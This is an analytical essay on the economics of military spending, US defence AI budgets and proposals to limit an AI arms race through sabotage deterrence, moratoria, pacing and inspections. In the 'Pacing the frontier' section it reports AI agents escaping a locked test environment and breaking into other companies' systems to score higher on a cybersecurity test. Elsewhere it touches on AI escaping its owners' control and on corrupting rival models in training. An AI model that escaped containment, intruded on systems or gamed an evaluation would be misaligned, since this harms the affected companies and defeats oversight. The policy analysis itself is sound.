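Military spending of 3 or 4 per cent of output may be worthwhile if it prevents wars that would cost much more. Benmelech and Monteiro use data on 161 countries over 75 years to test whether a country that spends more than usual in one year is more or less likely to be in conflict up to 20 years later. They count a country as in conflict if it takes part in fighting that kills at least 25 people in a year, which is true of 26 per cent of their observations. They control for permanent differences between countries, worldwide changes from year to year, and whether the country was already in conflict.

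More spending has no clear effect on conflict in the first few years, so the study does not support the fear that a build-up quickly provokes war. A country that raises its spending by 12 per cent in a single year is about 2 per cent less likely to be in conflict ten years later. The effect is small even for a long build-up. If a country raises its spending by 12 per cent every year for ten years, its spending triples and its risk of conflict falls by 8.3 per cent, which would lower the average risk from 26 per cent to about 24 per cent.

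The effect varies widely around the average. The same 12 per cent increase lowers the risk by 3.6 per cent in democracies but is associated with a 0.84 per cent higher risk in autocracies. It reduces civil conflict, especially in countries with deep ethnic divisions, but has no visible effect on conflict between states in this part of the study.

Benmelech and Monteiro study states more directly, using pairs of countries that fought each other, or backed each other's enemies, at least once. When a pair's joint spending rises by 11 per cent, the risk of conflict ten years later falls by about 5 per cent. That result includes indirect conflicts, such as support for the other country's enemies, and they find no significant effect for direct fighting alone. The sample contains at most 61 conflicts, and the average risk for a pair in any year is only 2 per cent.

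Governments often arm because they expect a war, which makes arms look more dangerous than they are. Benmelech and Monteiro therefore think the true effect is probably at least as favourable to deterrence as their estimates. That argument is weaker over a ten-year horizon. If governments arm when a threat is at its worst, and threats tend to fade, conflict will become less likely later even if the arms had no effect.

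The paper's estimates of what happens once fighting starts bear on decisiveness. Annual battle deaths rise by 1.8 per cent when all sides together spend 12 per cent more, but a country's own deaths fall by 3.4 per cent when that country spends 12 per cent more. The effect on victory is unclear because the introduction links a 0.52 per cent higher chance of winning to 12 per cent more spending, while a later passage links it to only 1 per cent more.

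If a country wins half its wars on average, the first version implies an m of about 0.1, which would mean that spending has little effect on who wins, and the second implies an m of about 1. Benmelech and Monteiro call the effect small, which fits the first version better. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of m, because many of the opponents were rebels whose spending nobody recorded, and rival states may have armed in response.

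### How much of the defence budget goes to AI

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, rejects the idea of a spending race in military AI. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, he estimated that AI accounts for about 1 per cent of the US defence budget, and said the real competition is over which military can adopt the technology.

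His estimate was about right for 2026. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) puts the total at $13.4 billion out of $1.01 trillion, or 1.3 per cent. Most of this was for drones, including $9.4 billion for aerial ones, so AI in a narrow sense took less than 1 per cent. An exact count is difficult because the money is scattered through hundreds of programmes (Sherman, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, 2025), and ordinary aircraft or missile programmes may also pay for AI software under another name.

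The Department of War's request for 2027, by contrast, includes $46 billion for government-owned AI computing infrastructure, $2.9 billion for other AI projects and $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them (*Mandatory Budget Overview*, 2026).

| What the count covers | Amount | Share of that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 request: AI and autonomy | $13.4 billion | 1.3% |
| 2027 request: AI infrastructure and projects | $48.9 billion | 3.4% |
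| 2027 request: the same, plus the drone programme | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |
| 2027 Senate committee bill: drones and counter-drone systems | $6.2 billion | 0.6% |

The Pentagon describes the drone programme as a multi-year investment, so the request overstates spending in a normal year. The Pentagon's budget slides also list $20.6 billion for other autonomous systems. MeriTalk describes the same sum as counter-drone money, most of it already in the drone programme, so adding it to the request might count some of the money twice.

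All of the $102.5 billion was in the part of the request that depended on reconciliation. The money at risk included funding for a small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Trimble reports in *Debrief* that the group began in late 2025 with $225 million and was due to receive $54.6 billion in 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes an additional $3 billion for the group.

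MeriTalk puts the full request for AI and joint command systems at $58.5 billion. Without the $46 billion for infrastructure, at most $12.5 billion would be left, or 1.2 per cent of the committee's bill. Scharre's estimate may therefore still be right in 2027, though the Pentagon requested several times as much. Even $46 billion is small beside the roughly $650 billion that four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

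### What automation could change

Widespread automation, in which machines do most of the work of producing goods and weapons, would remove some of the limits that have kept military spending low as a share of output in peacetime. The most important limit is probably that a conqueror gains little from seizing a modern economy, because much of its value is in the skills of people who can flee, resist or work badly. Data centres, power stations and robot factories, however, could keep producing for whoever controls them. Their owners could make conquest less profitable again by preparing to erase the software if defeated, or by building in switches that disable the machines.

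Weapons that need few people would free governments from having to find recruits, but in *The Rise and Fall of Armies*, easier substitution between soldiers and equipment changes only the mix of the two. If the elasticity of substitution were 3 instead of 1.2, a doubling of income would cut soldiers' share of the population by 75 per cent instead of 13 per cent, but spending would still level off at s/2. In this model, robot armies raise the burden only if they also raise the stake or make conflict more decisive.

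Higher incomes would raise the maximum share of output that a country could spend in an emergency. If each person needs $5,000 a year to live, a country that produces $20,000 per person can put at most 75 per cent of its output into a war, and one that produces $200,000 can put in 97.5 per cent. This hardly matters to rich countries in peacetime, because food already takes so little of their output that the factor 1 − f is close to one.

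Political resistance could weaken too. Governments have needed their citizens as soldiers, workers and taxpayers, and voters dislike both casualties and taxes. If machines did the fighting and most of the producing, citizens would have less to withhold. This may matter because Benmelech and Monteiro found that extra spending made conflict less likely only in democracies. Yet the American drone programme ran into trouble in 2026, although it put few soldiers at risk, because Congress objected to how the administration wanted to pay for it. That kind of resistance would continue even with robot armies.

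Debt also limits military spending. In *A wartime economy set to be different this time*, a column in The Star, the economist Allison Schrager cites the historian Niall Ferguson's argument that a power declines once it spends more on interest than on its military. The United States passed that point in 2024. Very fast growth would loosen this limit, because if the economy grew tenfold, a debt equal to a year's output would shrink to a tenth of a year's output.

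Other effects of automation would hold the burden down. Interceptors already destroy Russian long-range drones for less than the drones cost, and if similar defences worked against other weapons, attackers could seize less output. Saturation would also lower the burden as the economy grows. If a country needs a fixed number of weapons that can survive an attack, and spends 2 per cent of its output on them, the same force would take only 0.2 per cent after the economy had grown tenfold.

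High civilian returns give governments a reason to delay military spending. A dollar invested at 3 per cent a year is worth $1.34 after ten years, and at 20 per cent it is worth $6.19. A country that expects no war for a decade would do better to build factories first and convert them to weapons production later. But a rival might arm earlier and attack before the conversion.

Fast growth can also make peace easier to keep. In an extension of the model in *The Rise and Fall of Armies*, two countries meet repeatedly, and each can punish an attack by arming heavily for several rounds. Growth makes the punishment worse because the attacker gives up more future income. Suppose each round lasts ten years, and governments discount the future at 10 per cent a year and care only about average income. Under the paper's conditions, complete disarmament is stable if the economies grow by at least 3.7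 per cent a year. The result requires the victim to recover and punish the attacker. If the first successful attack ends the conflict for good, faster growth only makes the prize larger.

### Two scenarios for an automated economy

The scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts. In both, world output grows tenfold in 20 years, or about 12 per cent a year, and two equal blocs compete under the ratio form. The first column uses a stake of 5 per cent because, at m = 1, that stake gives the actual world military burden of 2025.

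| | 2025 | Scenario A: capture pays | Scenario B: defence holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake, s | 5% | 30% | 2% |
| Decisiveness, m | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Military burden | 2.5% | 26% | 1% |
| Military spending, at 2025 prices | $2.9 trillion | $300 trillion | $12 trillion |
| Output left for everything else | $113 trillion | $850 trillion | $1,140 trillion |

In Scenario A, an attacker can capture automated industry intact and run it, and better sensors have weakened nuclear retaliation. Most of the increase in the burden comes from the larger stake. If the stake rose to 30 per cent and m stayed at 1, the burden would be 15 per cent. If m rose to 2 and the stake stayed at 5 per cent, the burden would be only 4.9 per cent.

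After military spending, people in Scenario A would still have more than seven times as much left for everything else as in 2025. During the Second World War, governments had to ration food and fuel to free resources for the military, but a fast-growing economy could spend 26 per cent of its output on the military while living standards kept rising. Voters might therefore hardly notice the cost of the arms race.

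In Scenario B, nuclear deterrents survive, interceptors stay cheaper than the weapons they stop, and owners can disable their factories before an enemy takes them. Military spending falls by more than half as a share of output but quadruples in real terms because the economy is much larger. If saturation also limited real spending to twice its 2025 level, the share would be 0.5 per cent.

Judging by history, Scenario B is the better guess for a world at peace. China's economy has grown for decades without military spending rising as a share of output, and great powers with secure nuclear forces have not needed to spend close to a quarter of their output on their militaries. Few countries have come near that level outside a major war. The exceptions include Israel in the later 1970s, Oman and Saudi Arabia in the 1980s and, on the highest estimates, the Soviet Union and North Korea. But the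 share can change quickly when the stake changes. Ukraine's rose from 3.7 per cent in 2016 to 40 per cent in 2025, with most of the rise coming within two years of Russia's full-scale invasion. Automated factories that could switch from civilian goods to weapons with new software might allow a similar rise within months.

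## Proposals to limit an AI arms race

Rivals arm even when they expect to settle, because arms determine what each can demand.

Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, sets out the order of events. Each side arms first, since no court can enforce a promise not to. Then either side can start a war, or both can bargain. Suppose they dispute a prize worth T, and side i wins a war with probability pi and suffers an extra cost Ci if it loses. It will accept any share of the prize that is at least

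pi − (1 − pi)·Ci/T

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the defeated side loses a further 20, and side 1 has a 0.6 chance of winning. Side 1 would then accept a settlement of 52 or more and side 2 would accept 28 or more, so both prefer any split that gives side 1 between 52 and 72 to a war. If side 1 buys more arms and raises its chance of winning to 0.7, the range moves to between 64 and 84, and side 1 can expect about 12 more from a peaceful settlement.

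When two sides divide a prize by settlement, they arm more the more closely the division follows military strength. Skaperdas gives strength a weight γ, where γ = 1 means dividing the prize by each side's chance of winning and γ = 0 means dividing it equally. At m = 1, each side spends γT/4, where T is the prize. For a prize of 100, that is 25 at γ = 1, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and nothing at γ = 0. A rule that shared the benefits of AI without regard to military strength would therefore reduce arming, provided both sides expected the rule to last.

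### What can break a settlement

A transfer of land or money can keep the peace if each side knows roughly how strong the other will be. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) models a government that offers rebels a share of the country's resources before a random shock changes the rebels' strength. The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose two equal rivals each hold half of a prize worth 100, and a war would destroy 30. The winner would get the remaining 70, so a side that already has 50 gains by fighting only if its chance of winning is above 71 per cent.

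An even split guarantees peace if no surprise can push either side above 71 per cent. If a surprise could push either side above that limit, no split can guarantee peace, because giving one side a larger share gives the other more reason to fight. When war destroys only 10, the limit falls to 56 per cent. A sudden breakthrough in military AI could push a side above the limit.

Taylor also finds that the government stops guaranteeing peace while it still could. As uncertainty grows, the government first offers the rebels more, so that they will be satisfied even if they turn out to be strong. Beyond a certain point, the offer needed to guarantee peace is too large to be worthwhile, so the government offers less and accepts the risk of war.

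Fear of stalemate makes an armed peace more expensive. Caruso and Xiang's *War, Stalemate, and Military Spending* adds a possible draw to the guns-and-butter model and assumes that a draw destroys most of what the sides are fighting over. Both sides spend more to make a draw less likely. With resources of 10 each, spending rises from 5 to 5.2 if a draw destroys everything. In data on all states from 1886 to 1989, a dispute that ended in stalemate was associated with a military burden roughly 10 to nearly 50 per cent higher. It is less clear whether the added expense breaks agreements, since the prospect of stalemate also makes war less attractive.

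Lasting shifts in power threaten peace more directly. Suppose the prize yields 100 in every round, a war would permanently destroy 30 per cent of it, and each side values each round half as much as the one before. In Skaperdas's model, each side spends 35 on arms in every round of peace. Once both have armed for the first round, settling gives each side 50 now and 15 in each later round after arms spending, worth 65 in total. Fighting gives each side an even chance of winning 70 in every round with no further need for arms, which has an expected value of 70. Both sides therefore prefer war.

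This result depends on a war that settles the dispute permanently, which few wars do. But many people expect superintelligence to do so. If the first state to build it would dominate forever, its rival has little reason to accept a settlement that lasts only until superintelligence is built.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state makes a bid for AI dominance, rival great powers will sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether it succeeded or its builders lost control of it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction and think it already describes the position of the major powers.

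The proposed ladder of escalation starts with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training. It continues with open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Sabotage would reduce the stake, because a state gains less from racing if its rivals will probably stop it from finishing. Suppose dominance is worth 100, and sabotage would stop four out of five attempts to achieve it. The expected prize falls to 20, and at m = 1 two equal rivals each spend 5 on the race instead of 25. States would spend some of the saving on attacking and protecting data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think protection is a poor investment, since an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could still be hacked.

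The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because assured retaliation works after an attack, whereas sabotage must work before the rival finishes its project. The saboteur has to notice the project in time and agree with its rival about which projects are intolerable. A missile launch is unmistakable, but dangerous research would be harder to detect because it could run in a data centre that also serves customers.

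Covert sabotage is also a poor way to signal to a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which gives an attacker cover. A developer might also blame a rival for an ordinary fault and retaliate. To reduce these dangers, they want states to agree on the steps of escalation, build large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. They also want an understanding that states will not fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 limits on missile defence. The policy could start the war it was meant to prevent if either side misjudged how the other would respond to an attack.

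### A moratorium on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety. If the ban held, it would remove the largest prize from the contest.

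The usual objection to a pause is that a rival would defect. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and that each side would keep working in secret because neither could check on the other.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reply that a pause can be in a state's own interest. (Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute.) In their model a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI. The outcome depends on four variables:

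- **Capability gap, Δ.** This is the frontrunner's lead.
- **Winner's advantage, W.** A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- **Cost of uncontrolled AI, C.** Both states suffer this cost, measured against the value of a safe win. At C = 2, losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.
- **Technological uncertainty, σ.** When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). This is the difference form with k = 1/σ, so more uncertainty means a less decisive race.

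Each set of values leads to one of four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is for both states to pause. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, both outcomes are stable, and each state pauses only if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give two thresholds for two equal states. The states race below the first threshold, are in the world of Trust between the first and the second, and both pause above the second.

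| Winner's advantage, W | Uncertainty, σ | Both may pause if C is above | Both will pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause possible under a wider range of conditions because losing does less harm. Greater uncertainty has the same effect because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning. If an equal rival pauses, racing raises that chance from 50 to 82 per cent when uncertainty (σ) is 0.1, but only to 68 per cent when it is 0.2.

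A clear lead has mixed effects. With Δ = 0.2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the frontrunner wins 88 per cent of the time if both sides make the same choice. Once C is above 1.4, the frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the frontrunner pauses, and it keeps racing until C reaches 3.6.

The model's assumptions about a moratorium are more optimistic than they look. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely, so each still has a chance of winning. That describes a careful slowdown better than a ban. The 15 per cent risk is assumed from surveys of researchers, and the model has only one round, so it leaves out the possibility that a state pauses for a year and then resumes. In practice, the cost that leaders perceive also matters. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters,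 polls and new government safety institutes as signs that this perceived cost is rising, but none of these shows that a government would give up a lead.

### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, which are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. The paper argues that the more these assumptions hold, the more dangerous a race would be. China would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. An AI able to overpower a nuclear state would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democracy.

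They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same, so verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

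That figure depends on the payoffs. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2 also face a trust dilemma, but the temptation is greater.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| State races | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Both papers support cooperation, but the second set of payoffs requires far more trust, since a state should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman have shown that racing is dangerous on its supporters' own assumptions, but a government might still race if it thought its rival would anyway. In their own example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own AI but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back.

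### Pacing the frontier

AI companies face a similar problem with one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment in July and broke into at least two other companies' systems to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

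A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the signers wanted the means to slow down if necessary. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that both companies endorsed the text.

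The letter's proposal would mainly help companies check on their rivals, which would give them less reason to race out of fear. It would not limit anyone, and if governments don't build and use the tools, the race will go on as before. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and urged the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing.

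Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed three steps the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, outside evaluators would work inside every leading company with the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do at banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this would need government support because the law restricts what companies can agree among themselves. The third step is coordination with authoritarian states, to the extent it can be verified.

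*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

The law's speed limit would change the contest more than its other parts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the law would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. With a 75-day wait, a developer could go through fewer than five generations of models a year, however fast its AI worked. A small lead would have less chance to grow into a permanent one, which would lower the stake.

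Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) treats this delay as the main news in the essay. A company that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of doing so, which may explain why Anthropic's voluntary wait is so much shorter than the one it wants for everybody.

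The same problem arises between countries. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was three months behind the best public closed ones, and a wait of 60 to 90 days is nearly that long. If only American companies had to wait, a Chinese developer could close much of that gap. It might gain less than the full 60 to 90 days, because followers that learn by copying leaders slow down when the leaders do.

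Amodei proposes to keep restricting exports of AI chips to China, which makes it more expensive for China to compete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But the controls may make cooperation on safety harder, since China would have to cooperate while accepting a permanent disadvantage. Japan, for example, left the Washington treaty system because it resented the ratio that limited its navy.

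Critics also worry about who would write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects that Amodei's company is winning it and should not set the pace for its competitors. Rules can favour large companies without anyone intending it. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10 per cent for one that earns $500 million.

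Exempting small developers would solve this problem until one of them caught up. Mowshowitz objects instead that the safety standards Anthropic hopes others will copy are too low, so a race to match them does not justify a race to superintelligence. Both objections are reasons for someone other than the companies to set the standards, but weak reasons for having no standards.

### Guterres's call and the Paris Call

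International proposals have so far been less demanding than Amodei's outline. On 23 November 2026, Al Jazeera reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight. Oversight would give countries better information, and a framework could later set limits that reduced the stake. But a year is short for such a negotiation, and the UN cannot force a great power to admit inspectors.

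Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signers promised to warn one another about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Shared warnings should help, as they do in cyber defence, because developers can learn from one another's accidents. But the Paris Call sets no common limits on risk and no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so it does not cover the main rivalry.

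The United States and China have taken a smaller step by themselves, a hotline on which they can report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomes it in his second essay. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it cannot slow a race.

### What inspectors can count

Any limit on AI has to be based on something a rival can observe, and large physical things are the easiest to observe. A data centre big enough to train a frontier model shows up in satellite images and draws as much electricity as a city. Its chips come from very few factories, so governments can track shipments, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding features that report each chip's location. Katzke and Futerman would add whistleblowers and outside auditors, so that anyone who cheated would have to evade several kinds of checks at once.

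Counting chips shows how much computing a country has, but not how the country uses it. The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model or run thousands of automated researchers. Satellites also cannot detect better algorithms. Suppose a treaty limits the size of training runs, and each year developers need only a third as much computing as the year before to get the same result. After two years, a run one-ninth of the permitted size could produce the system that the limit was meant to prevent. A finished model is even harder to control, because it fits on a few storage devices and anyone who steals a copy can run it.

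To check how a rival uses its chips, inspectors must enter its facilities, where they may see more than they need to. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this risk is the main reason arms control is rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. This balance is difficult to strike with AI because civilian and military systems look alike and run throughout the economy.

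Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to monitor because it would need the largest data centres and could be kept separate from ordinary services. That was a fair description in 2024, but it is less convincing now that companies use their commercial models to help build the next ones. Katzke and Futerman also warned that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites would make control harder.

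Deterrence by sabotage also makes inspections harder to arrange. An inspector who learns how a data centre cools its chips also learns how to disable the centre, so a state that expects sabotage has more reason to keep inspectors out. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect sites and report only whether each one complied. They call this speculative, and both governments would first have to trust the inspecting AI.

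Embedded evaluators are the most practical way to see how companies use their models, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could tell whether a company had kept to a waiting period, which can't be determined by counting chips. But they need access, which a government can grant to its own citizens much more easily than to a rival's.

Even imperfect inspections can be enough if the temptation to cheat is moderate. Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to comply or to cheat, and inspectors detect cheating 80 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean inspection, the state can be 83 per cent sure that its rival is complying, just above the 79 per cent it needed in the example based on Roussel and colleagues. If inspectors detect cheating only 60 per cent of the time, the state can be only 71 per cent sure after a clean inspection, so it should race.
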